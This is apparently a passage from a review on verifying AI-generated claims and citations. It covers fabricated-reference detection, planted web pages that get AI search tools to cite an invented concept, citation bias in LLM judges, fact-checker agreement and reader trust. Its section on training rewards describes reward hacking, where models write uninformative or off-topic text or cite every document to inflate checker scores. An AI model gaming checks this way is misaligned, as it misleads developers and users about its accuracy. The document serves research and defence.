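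These requirements would exclude many genuine theses, preprints and reports. A checker should therefore tag a reference that fails them "unverifiable", not "fabricated", and state what is missing. *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar* recommends that search engines let users filter results by type of publication and quality control. The tag could also show this information, such as "preprint, no peer review". Editorial control does not guarantee that a paper is genuine, as the 19 fabricated papers in indexed journals show.

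Tay also describes a way to stop a model from inventing references. Much as in Solatorio's method for numbers, the model writes only the identifier of a retrieved passage, and a program checks the identifier and fills in the full reference from the database. This works well for a fixed collection of documents but is harder to apply to the open web.

Naboulsi trained a simple classifier to detect fabricated citations from the internal activity of one small model as the model processed its own citations. Once trained, the classifier needs no catalogue. On questions not used in training, it separated fabricated citations from real ones with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance on this task. The method requires access to the model's internals, and Naboulsi cautions that the result doesn't show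 that the model knows a citation is false.

### Web pages written to be found

A support check compares a claim with a page, so whoever writes the page can influence the verdict. In *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, Southern (October 2026) reported an experiment in which researchers invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools cite. Within a week, four tools that search the English-language web had cited it. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly had no such effect.

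A likely explanation is that nobody else had written about the invented concept, so a search could return only the planted pages. On a familiar topic, a planted page competes with many others, some of which will contradict it.

Tests with false stories spread by governments fit this explanation. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote queries based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked these narratives and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda tends to attract fact-checks that a chatbot can find, but a newly invented term has none.

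This matters for fabricated citations because nobody else has written about an invented study either. Suppose three blogs then describe the invented article on Philippine interest rates and repeat its conclusion. Searching for either the title or the claim that lower rates raised household spending finds the blogs. A checker that requires three supporting pages would tag the claim "verified", although all three rely on the invented article.

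To fix this, the checker should find out where the pages got their information and try to retrieve any document that several of them cite. If every page is recent and none comes from a publisher with editorial control, "unverifiable" is a safer verdict. The tool by Boonsanong and colleagues partly addresses the problem by letting readers exclude types of source.

A checker can also search for the term without the claim. People who disagree with a genuine economic finding usually discuss it too, while a planted one may appear only on pages that promote it. These rules would also flag some genuine local news and new research, which at first appear on only a few recent pages.

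### Models influenced by the look of a citation

Even when the evidence is sound, a language model may react to the mere presence of a citation. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) built a benchmark called AuthorityBench to measure this. They took 110,282 claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, roughly half true and half false, and added either a real citation or a fabricated one, consisting of an author, a venue and a year. They also presented each claim without a citation for comparison.

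Seven models responded to the claims. Another model, which had the right answers, marked each response as accurate or not. The table shows how often the models erred on true claims.

| Model | No citation | Fabricated citation | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 43.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 37.3% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 47.1% | 15.0 |
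| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 22.7% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 36.8% | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.5% | 24.1% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 16.3% | 3.2 |

Real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, by 2.8 to 15.6 points. The effect was largest for general knowledge and smallest for legal claims. In general knowledge, some models were wrong about more than three quarters of the true claims with fabricated citations, but even the "real" citations in that subject came from unrelated fields, so no citation fitted its claim.

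On false claims, fabricated citations lowered the error rate by up to 13.9 points for Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. They raised it by up to 4.6 points for Phi-4 Mini and the two Gemma models, and hardly changed it for DeepSeek.

Attaching a fabricated citation seems to have made Llama, Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini more likely to reject any claim, since they did worse on true claims and better on false ones. This seems to explain their errors on true claims better than a response to authority, the explanation Khurana and colleagues give. The effect was also about the same, with no consistent difference, whether the invented article was attributed to a famous journal or an obscure one, which is hard to explain if the models were deferring to authority. In a checker, this tendency to reject claims would cause false alarms more than false acceptances.

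AuthorityBench gave models a claim and a citation but no source text to compare, so it did not test checkers. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, came closer by asking models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 500 questions. They added fabricated citations and scholarly language to the incorrect answers only. They tried two remedies: warning the model about this bias before it judged, and telling it to criticise its first verdict and reconsider. The figures are the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give about 50%.

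| Judge | Ordinary instructions | Warning | Self-criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0 | 74.8 | 65.6 |

These judges seemed to defer to the citations. In a parallel test based on the same question set, Yin and colleagues made the incorrect answers sound confident but gave them no citations. Claude Opus chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, and the other two models scored above 92%, so the questions themselves were not especially hard.

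The warning worked better than self-criticism in all three models. Of the 106 choices that Claude Opus first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and self-criticism corrected 28. When criticising its choice, the model typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described its choice as unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

In Yin and colleagues' test, no correct answer carried a citation, so a judge that always rejected the answer with citations would have scored 100%. The warning may also make a judge distrust genuine citations, which this test would not have detected. A developer should therefore test the warning on correct, well-cited claims before using it in a checker.

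A simpler precaution is to hide the reference from the judge. One program can check whether the work exists, while the judge receives only the claim and the passage, without the author, journal or year. AuthorityBench offers some indirect support for this. In most models, citations that opened the sentence with "According to" were among the most disruptive. A bare name and year did the least harm in six of the seven models. Neither team tested hiding the citation from a judge.

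### Checks used as training rewards

Developers can also use a checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the model can score well by doing something easier than being accurate and useful, training can teach it to do that instead. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can happen without the developer or the model intending to deceive anyone.

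FActScore, which reports the share of an answer's claims that a source supports, is easy to inflate. A biography that only repeats that its subject is a person gets a perfect score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two older models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies. Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 54%, its uninformative ones 83% and its repetitive ones 78%. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 82% with uninformative text.

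Their countermeasure, CORE, filters the claims before checking them. It removes a claim if another selected claim already implies it, and gives more weight to informative claims. The weight of a claim c is

w(c) = −log P(c | facts that are obvious for this kind of text)

For biographies, the obvious facts include that the subject exists and breathes. With natural logarithms, a claim has a weight of 0.01 if it is 99% likely given those facts and 4.6 if it is 1% likely. CORE then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight and calculates the usual score from it.

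With the CORE filter, Mistral's ordinary biographies scored 50%, its uninformative ones 36% and its repetitive ones 22%. GPT-2's uninformative biographies fell below 1%. A drawback is that the filter also lowered the score of ordinary medical answers from 83% to 71%. It relies on other language models to judge which claims are obvious or redundant, and those models can make mistakes.

A model can also earn a high score by leaving things out or changing the subject. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with VeriScore, which checks claims against Google results. In an early experiment, they asked who Leon Wildes was. The model described him as an immigration attorney, wrote that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. A checker would mark nearly every claim as supported,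 although the answer contained almost no information about Wildes.

Chen and colleagues therefore rewarded three qualities together:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × R

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, so the first term measures accuracy. The second term rewards detail. R is meant to keep the answer relevant. It is 1 if a language model rates the answer higher than one by the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The developer sets the weights λ and μ.

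The table compares results for several versions of the reward, averaged over six test sets. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
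| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, little weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues found that the reward for accuracy and detail produced the most accurate answers but the worst overall, because the model added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. Rewarding relevance fixed most of this with a small loss of accuracy, but the problem returned when they gave detail more weight.

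Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding accuracy alone makes answers shorter and less detailed, yet in the table the number of supported claims rose. This may be because the formula's accuracy term itself discourages very short answers. An answer with a single correct claim scores 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5, whereas one with 50 correct claims scores 50 ÷ 51 = 0.98. Supported claims did fall, from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer, in a simpler form of training in which the model imitated its own most accurate answers.

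Chen and colleagues used different language models for training and for the final test, but they applied VeriScore's method in both, and no people checked the answers. Some of the accuracy gain could therefore come from the trained model writing claims that VeriScore tends to accept. A developer can guard against this by keeping a different kind of checker, or a sample of human verdicts, out of the training.

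Rewards for citations have a similar weakness. A research agent, a model that searches and reads over many steps, can make sure it cites the right document by citing every document it found. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) calls this "citation hacking". Its reward uses a second model's score for whether the cited documents contain every step needed for the answer, minus a penalty for irrelevant documents. The score and the penalty roughly correspond to citation recall and citation precision.

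An agent could still cite a suitable document without having used it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) addresses this by corrupting the cited evidence during training. An agent that relied on the evidence should then become less confident that it was helpful, and training rewards this drop. The agent also gets no reward for citations if it answers without searching. But an agent could, in principle, learn to lower its confidence whenever a text looks damaged and still write its answer from memory. A stronger test would check whether the answer itself changes, as Abbas and colleagues did in their experiments.

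It is less clear how far such pressure explains the invented citations in ordinary chatbots. Answer length explains only part of the problem. In Naboulsi's experiment, asking post-trained models for a longer answer raised the share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 45%, far less than asking for citations did. Rewards may not be the main cause either, because most of the increase over pretrained models came from the first stage of post-training, in which a model imitates example answers, and only the later stages reward preferred answers. The models may have learned from the examples that a good answer has references, without learning how to find real ones. To separate the effect of rewards from that of imitation, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and compare how often they invent citations.

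## What retrieval cannot settle

Some claims stay undecided or get a misleading label even when the search works, the checker reads carefully and nobody has planted false pages. A search can return only what someone has written, and many false claims have no written refutation yet.

### When nobody has published a refutation

The benchmark FEVER contains the false claim that Telemundo is an English-language television network. Any page that describes Telemundo as a Spanish-language network refutes it. A claim that circulated during the pandemic, that half a million sharks could be killed to make the COVID-19 vaccine, was harder to refute. If it were true, news organisations would probably have reported it, but since it was false, nobody had a reason to publish an article saying that vaccine makers were not killing sharks. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, refuted the claim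 by tracing it to the mistaken assumption that the vaccines contained squalene, a substance harvested from sharks. A search today finds PolitiFact's article, but a search on the day the claim appeared could not have found it.

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) argue that most misinformation is like the shark claim. They took 100 false or mostly false claims from PolitiFact and Snopes, another fact-checking site, and set aside 25 that involved things like doctored images or scam pages. They then read how the fact-checkers had refuted the other 75.

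| Main way of refuting the claim | Claims |
|---|---|
| Evidence that contradicts the claim by itself | 20 |
| Evidence against the source or reasoning behind the claim | 35 |
| Showing that the claim came from an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trustworthy evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Expert statements alone | 1 |

A program that searches for evidence against the wording of a claim could therefore refute 20 of the 75, or 27%. For 49 others, the fact-checkers first had to establish where the claim came from. One of these was that 90% of rural women and 55% of all women in Morocco are illiterate. No comparable statistics exist, so an ordinary checker could at best tag the claim "unverifiable", even though it looks like a simple database lookup. The fact-checkers rejected it because it relied on a ten-year-old document from USAID, the American aid agency.

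The 27% applies to rumours that fact-checkers considered worth checking, not to the ordinary figures in an AI explanation. But an invented article is like the shark claim, because nobody publishes a notice that it does not exist.

Benchmarks can hide the problem, because researchers usually collect the evidence after the fact-checkers have published. Glockner and colleagues examined 16,244 false claims in MultiFC, one such dataset, and found that at least 69.7% came with text that was from a fact-check or discussed the verdict. A small model they trained on PolitiFact's claims chose the right rating 59% of the time when the evidence contained such text and 26% of the time when it did not. In *Recon, Answer, Verify*, Shukla, Dutta and Bhattacharyya (2025) removed all later analysis from 2,982 PolitiFact claims by hand, and the average macro-F1 of the models they tested fell by 22%.

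Models do very well when given an existing fact-check. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. Web search helped only moderately, although the fact-checks were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised macro-F1 by 233% on average. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the improvement mostly measures whether a model can find the right summary and copy the answer.

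### Whether longer searches help

Glockner and colleagues wrote about systems that searched for the content of a claim and then classified what they found. A current research agent can open pages, trace a claim to its origin and search again, roughly as the fact-checkers did with the Moroccan figures.

In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested such agents under realistic conditions. Each agent could make a total of up to 30 searches or page visits. They blocked fact-checking sites, pages published after the claim and undated pages. Their own agent, also called OpenFC, is a version of Qwen3-8B that they trained to decide when to search, read or stop.

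| System | Tool calls per claim | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B without search | 0 | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B with search | 2.3 | 50.6% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 8.9 | 52.4% |
| OpenFC | 9.1 | 70.4% |
| MiroThink | 17.5 | 60.5% |

Searching helped, but the agent that searched most was not the most accurate. OpenFC's average combines 84% accuracy on the three benchmarks that supplied its training claims with 57% on the other three, where GPT-5.4 averaged 54% without searching.

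OpenFC was right 75.4% of the time on AVeriTeC, a benchmark of real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. This does not necessarily contradict Glockner and colleagues, because an agent can reach the right verdict without finding a refutation. About 57% of the claims in AVeriTeC's training set are false, so an agent that rejects whatever it cannot confirm will often be right.

A fact-checking model may also have learned in training whether a claim proved true, which will not help it with new claims. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, gave Qwen3-14B claims from AVeriTeC without any evidence, then replaced the names in them with placeholders. The share of true claims that it recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. Hiding names also removes information that a model could reason from, so they repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates nearly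 all the claims. GPT-2-XL accepted more of the true claims after the change. Lu and Setiawan conclude that most of Qwen's drop came from losing cues to outcomes it had memorised.

They also tried to date the web pages in AVeriTeC. For 54% of the claims, they found no page that was demonstrably published before the claim. That figure overstates the problem, because about 60% of the evidence had no recoverable publication date. Qwen3-14B was right 78.2% of the time when it saw only evidence dated before the claim and 84.4% when it saw all the evidence. The gain from seeing everything was 9.0 percentage points for claims with no evidence dated before them and 3.1 points for the rest. On QuanTemp++, whose creators had already filtered the evidence by date, the gain was negligible.

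Longer searches help when a true record exists. *DRNOISE* (2026) tested research agents on questions where some documents gave a direct but false answer and accurate records were also available. Agents that adopted the false answer tended to have searched less and covered fewer of the records. More searching would have helped with the shark claim only if the agent had also looked for the reasoning behind it.

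Other researchers have started to build that step. Struß and colleagues accept that counter-evidence may not exist for a false claim, so one of their 2026 competition tasks is to find the paper behind a post such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". A checker could then compare the post with the study's findings.

### Facts that change

A claim can also be true when its source is published but false by the time a model repeats it. In August 2026, Walters, Chen and Toni asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal (*Retrieved but Not Read*, 2026). Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but the model answered yes. It had searched once and opened none of the 18 results, and it cited an article on PayPal's own website.

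A model can avoid some outdated answers by opening the page instead of relying on search extracts. Across seven model set-ups, 6.4% of answers based only on search extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3% of those that cited a page the model had opened. In a separate test on sports transfers, Gemma 4 accepted 14 of 50 outdated claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when Walters and colleagues put the page in the prompt. Neither opening the page nor supplying it in the prompt helps until someone updates the page, which can take hours or weeks.

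Opinion about the evidence can change too. Lu and Setiawan give the example of the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook treated it as false in April 2020 and removed posts that repeated it, then allowed them again in May 2021 after the hypothesis began to attract serious attention. A tag should therefore show the dates of the check and the source, so readers can see how old the verdict is.

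### Causes and forecasts

According to the invented explanation of Philippine growth, the economy grew "mainly because lower interest rates raised household spending". A checker might confirm that rates fell and spending rose, but the claim also depends on how much households would have spent if rates had stayed the same, which no database can record. Economists estimate that amount with statistical models, and different assumptions give different estimates.

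A search can find estimates of how lower rates affected household spending. It might verify the statement "According to the central bank, lower rates raised household spending", but that would confirm only that the bank holds this view. A verification tag that leaves out "According to the central bank" presents the bank's view as fact.

Retrieval can more easily weaken a causal claim than establish one. Suppose an AI-generated explanation says that a cut in interest rates caused this year's increase in spending, but the retrieved data show that spending had been rising since January and the central bank first cut rates in August. The cut could then explain little of the increase, unless households had spent more in anticipation of it.

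Blame is harder still to check, because it adds a judgement about responsibility. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Good Way to Fact-Check Public Figures in Real Time?* describes how the Associated Press rated statements blaming President Donald Trump for a government shutdown as half-truths, because "it takes two sides to shut down the government". Critics objected that nobody can fact-check blame, and that the check left out who had proposed what in the budget dispute.

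A forecast, such as "the economy will grow 6% next year", has no answer to retrieve yet. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) illustrates the difference this makes. The researchers used past forecasting questions with known outcomes and asked Google for pages from before each outcome. The date filter often failed, and for 41% of 393 questions at least one page directly revealed the answer. They then had a model make forecasts from the pages and measured its Brier score:

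Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.10 with pages that strongly hinted at or revealed the outcome, but 0.24 with leak-free pages, hardly better than always saying 50%. Good forecasters can do better than that on many questions, but their forecasts are still estimates and should not be described as verified.

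### True statements that mislead

Even a correct figure can give a false impression if the writer picks a convenient starting point. If a country's output was 100 in 2019, 90 in 2020 and 97 in 2021, then "Output rose 7.8% in 2021" and "Output was 3% lower in 2021 than two years earlier" are both true. A database check would confirm either sentence, even in an explanation that used only the first and suggested a boom, or only the second and hid the recovery.

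A program could recalculate the change from several starting years and warn the reader when the direction reverses, but it could not decide which comparison is fair, because that depends on the question. A reader asking whether the recession is over needs the first figure, while one asking whether the country has made up its losses needs the second.

A claim can also attach a true figure to the wrong thing. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) cites the claim that members of the US Congress gave themselves a 21% pay raise in 2022. Their salaries had not changed since 2009, but the 2022 spending bill had increased their office budgets. A search for "Congress" and "21%" would have found many matches.

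An explanation can also draw an unsound conclusion from accurate facts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that some errors in reports by AI research agents came from reasoning rather than from sources. The reports reversed cause and effect, merged separate findings into one claim, dropped qualifications or extended a result to a field where nobody had tested it. Suppose one study finds that lower rates raised spending on cars in Manila, and another finds that national spending rose. An explanation might cite both to conclude that lower rates raised spending nationwide. Both citations would be genuine, but the studies would not support that conclusion.

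To catch this, a checker has to treat the conclusion as a separate claim, which careless splitting can discard.

### How far professional fact-checkers agree

Better software alone might solve the remaining problems if careful people with enough time reached the same verdict on every claim. Several studies have tested how often they do.

| Study | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues | Three fact-checkers on 207 news articles | All three chose the same category for 49% |
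| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 matching claims | Identical ratings for 70% |
| Markowitz and colleagues | The Washington Post and PolitiFact on Donald Trump's statements as president | Moderate agreement on how deceptive a statement was, nearly complete agreement that it was false or misleading |
| Lim | The Washington Post and PolitiFact on candidates' statements | Fairly good agreement on clear cases, much less on "Half True" and "Mostly False" |

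*Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) reports how three fact-checkers rated articles that Facebook had selected partly because its software had flagged them as possibly misleading. The fact-checkers labeled each article "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell", and each chose a different label for 9% of the articles. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the others.

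Lee and colleagues are more optimistic. They examined the 228 pairs of claims with different ratings and found only one real contradiction, attributing nearly all the other differences to the rating scales, the emphasis, the exact wording or the date of the check. But a difference in emphasis can be a real disagreement about what a claim means. On the congressional pay raise, Snopes chose "False" and PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" because of the office budgets. A system trained on both would receive two labels for the same facts.

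The near-complete agreement in Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, also deserves less weight. The Washington Post's database contained only false and misleading statements, and the main comparison left out those that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, so the two fact-checkers had little room to disagree about the basic verdict. The pattern in Lim (2018), *Checking how fact-checkers check*, fits the other studies best. Professionals mostly agree about plain truths and falsehoods but disagree about statements that are partly right. A checker with a single "verified" tag has to either apply it to those statements or withhold it.

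### Whether political claims are facts at all

Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argue that the idea of fact-checking is itself flawed. They object that fact-checkers rate a statement containing several facts as if it were one fact, and rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events happen. In their view, both practices assume that facts are unambiguous and not open to genuine political debate.

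In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently. Amazeen also presented a study in which fact-checkers agreed closely with one another, and argued that their work remains useful as long as some deception is unambiguous.

Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement among fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, since they could agree because they share political biases. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

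Uscinski is right about that difference, but it does not discredit fact-checking as a whole. Glockner and colleagues cite a 2021 study that judged 11% of PolitiFact's claims uncheckable, which leaves a large majority that someone can check. Splitting a statement into claims also answers the first objection, at least in part, because that objection applies fully only when a system gives the entire Philippine sentence one verdict.

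### Errors in the answer keys

Researchers measure a checker against human labels, which also contain errors. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral-level specialists to check claims from AI research reports in their own fields. They mixed in hidden test claims with known answers, and four fifths of these test claims contained a deliberate error. The specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They must therefore have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, and about half if they recognised every correct claim.

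If specialists labelled the rest of an answer key no more accurately than they labelled the hidden claims, a perfect checker would score only 60.8% on it. Most of the hidden claims were faulty, and ordinary claims may be easier to label, but the result suggests that specialists working alone produce poor answer keys for long technical reports.

Huang and colleagues then let AI agents challenge the labels. An agent that disagreed had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. People seem to be much better at judging a specific objection than at finding every error unprompted. An error that neither the specialist nor any agent notices still never comes up for review.

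Clerical errors are easier to fix. Besides finding answers in FinanceBench that differ by a factor of 100, Tesseract Academy found that the dataset's page numbers start from zero. All 187 evidence pages that the audit could locate were one page later in the PDF than the number suggested, so a researcher who took the numbers literally would mark a correct search as wrong. Labels can also become outdated. Among 100 claims that Glockner and colleagues examined by hand in MultiFC, five had become true after someone first made them.

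### Why a second lookup may add nothing

Uscinski's point about agreement also applies to software. Having a second system look up each claim that the first one found may catch errors, but how much it helps depends on whether the two can make the same mistake.

Suppose 10% of false claims have a page that repeats them in a given search index. The model that writes the explanation searches one index, and the checker searches another. If the errors in the two indexes are independent, the share of false claims that pass both lookups is

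0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

If the model and the checker use the same index, the checker finds the page the model's error came from. The second lookup removes none of the errors that survived the first, so 10% still pass.

Most real pairs of indexes fall in between. For any pair, the share of false claims that passes is p × q, where p is the chance that the first index repeats a false claim and q is the chance that the second also repeats it when the first does.

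| Relation between the indexes | p | q | False claims that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Half of the errors shared | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Same index | 10% | 100% | 10% |

Two web search engines are unlikely to be independent, because they cover many of the same pages. The 10% may also be too low for rumours. Glockner and colleagues sampled 100 false claims from MultiFC and found that misinformation pages supported 35 of them. At that rate, two independent indexes would let through 12% of false claims, compared with 35% for a shared index. However, they had selected claims for which their software found no fact-check, so the 35% does not describe false claims in general.

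Changing the model but not its sources may not help much. Walters and colleagues took the questions that GPT-5.6 Luna had got wrong with its own search and gave them to Luna and six other set-ups with a fixed list of search results. For seven of nine kinds of failure, the same questions tended to cause failures again.

A second lookup is more useful when it goes to a different kind of source. For the Philippine growth rate, checking a news article and the national accounts is better than checking two news articles, provided the checker retrieves the official figure itself and not a report of it. The claim about the main cause of growth has no comparable official source, and a second search would probably return the same few commentaries.

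## How citations affect readers' trust

Researchers distinguish trust, which is how far readers say they believe an answer, from reliance, which is what they do with it, because the two can differ. Readers may check an AI explanation they trust before using it, or copy one they doubt for lack of time.

To measure trust, researchers ask people to rate an answer, for example from 1 to 10. To measure reliance, they ask people a question, show them the system's answer and record whether they submit the same one. Some people would have given that answer anyway. On a question with two options, someone who ignored the system and guessed would agree with it half the time. The change in agreement after researchers add a feature such as citations is therefore more informative than the level of agreement. More agreement is an improvement only if the system is right, and agreeing with a wrong answer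 is called overreliance.

### Relevant and random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues let 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions on any subject. Each participant saw answers with no citations, one citation or five. A citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant pointed at it. Some participants saw addresses from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer, while others saw addresses taken at random from earlier participants' questions. Even the relevant pages were added after ChatGPT had written the answer, so they did not necessarily support it.

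Ding and colleagues asked participants to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, the researchers found that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation.

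Answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower on trust than answers with relevant ones, and about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but they did not test the 0.13-point difference across all answers, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. Their analysis also treats one person's ten ratings as independent, which makes every difference look more certain than it is. A safer conclusion is that random citations did not noticeably reduce trust compared with no citations.

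One reason may be that participants seldom looked at the citations. They pointed at a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%), and 83 of the 197 people shown citations did so at least once.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. But they chose when to check, so this does not show that checking causes distrust. They may have checked because they already doubted the answer, as Ding and colleagues had predicted based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. Some questions might also make people both more doubtful and more curious.

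Each participant rated an answer only once, so we can't tell from the data whether people doubted an answer before or after checking its citations. If discovering a random address had damaged people's trust in the chatbot, their ratings of the next few answers should have fallen, but Ding and colleagues found no significant change. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen group to check the citations and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

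### Valid and invalid references

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 people, recruited to match the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Participants read answers that Google's AI Overviews had given to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. They rated each answer from 1 to 7 on how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings after reversing the bias rating. Randomly assigned groups of about 800 saw the same text in different forms, including one with no references and one with clickable references.

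References raised trust by 0.09 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When Li and Aral reshuffled participants among the groups 500 times on a computer, a difference this large arose by chance about 3% of the time. The effect is probably real but small. By comparison, trust was 0.21 points lower when participants read that few other users had found such answers helpful than when they read that most had.

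To test whether reference quality mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the answers, replacing one reference with a bad one. The bad reference was a broken link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in the other two. It lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

This result does not show how people react when they discover a bad reference. Each answer's other references were valid, so most participants would have had to open the right link to notice a problem. Few could have opened many links, because participants who were shown references made only about one extra click for every three answers, counting clicks anywhere on the page.

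Li and Aral left the other two answers unedited because Google's originals already contained errors. The answer about fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, such as raising government spending and cutting taxes, and it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Showing the references still significantly increased trust in this answer. The effect was individually significant for only two other answers.

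### Green and orange highlighting

Another group in the same experiment saw answers with coloured highlighting. Li and Aral describe the colours as showing the model's confidence, but they applied the colours by hand, marking statements with valid references in green and claims that conflicted with online evidence in orange. They explained the colours to participants in the wording of Google's double-check. The experiment is therefore better evidence about verification tags than about a model's own confidence.

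On average, highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Some answers had both colours and others had only orange, and trust was 0.34 points lower for those with only orange. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the model's confidence is high or low. Their own figures do not support this. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, the effect of showing both colours was about

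−0.157 + (0.338 ÷ 2) ≈ +0.01

which is close to zero. Almost all of the loss of trust therefore came from answers with only orange. Nobody saw an answer with only green, so the experiment cannot show whether green raises trust. Some of the loss may also have been justified, since orange marked claims with evidence against them.

Participants spent about 5 seconds less on each answer with highlighting than on the same answer without it, and they spent the least time on answers highlighted only in orange, the warning colour. Li and Aral did not measure whether the colours helped participants avoid errors. Experiments with claim-level verdicts address that question.

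### Sources and overreliance

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured reliance directly. They gave 308 people eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question was hard enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Participants saw an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. The answer came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both.

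The table shows how often participants submitted the same answer as Theta.

| Shown with the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When Theta gave no explanation, sources raised agreement with its right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with its wrong answers by 10. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources reduced overreliance, but about two thirds of participants still gave Theta's wrong answer.

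The best design depends on how often the system is right. When Theta was wrong half the time, participants scored 52.6% with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have scored 69.2% with sources alone and 74.2% with both. An explanation can therefore improve overall accuracy while making people more likely to accept the system's errors.

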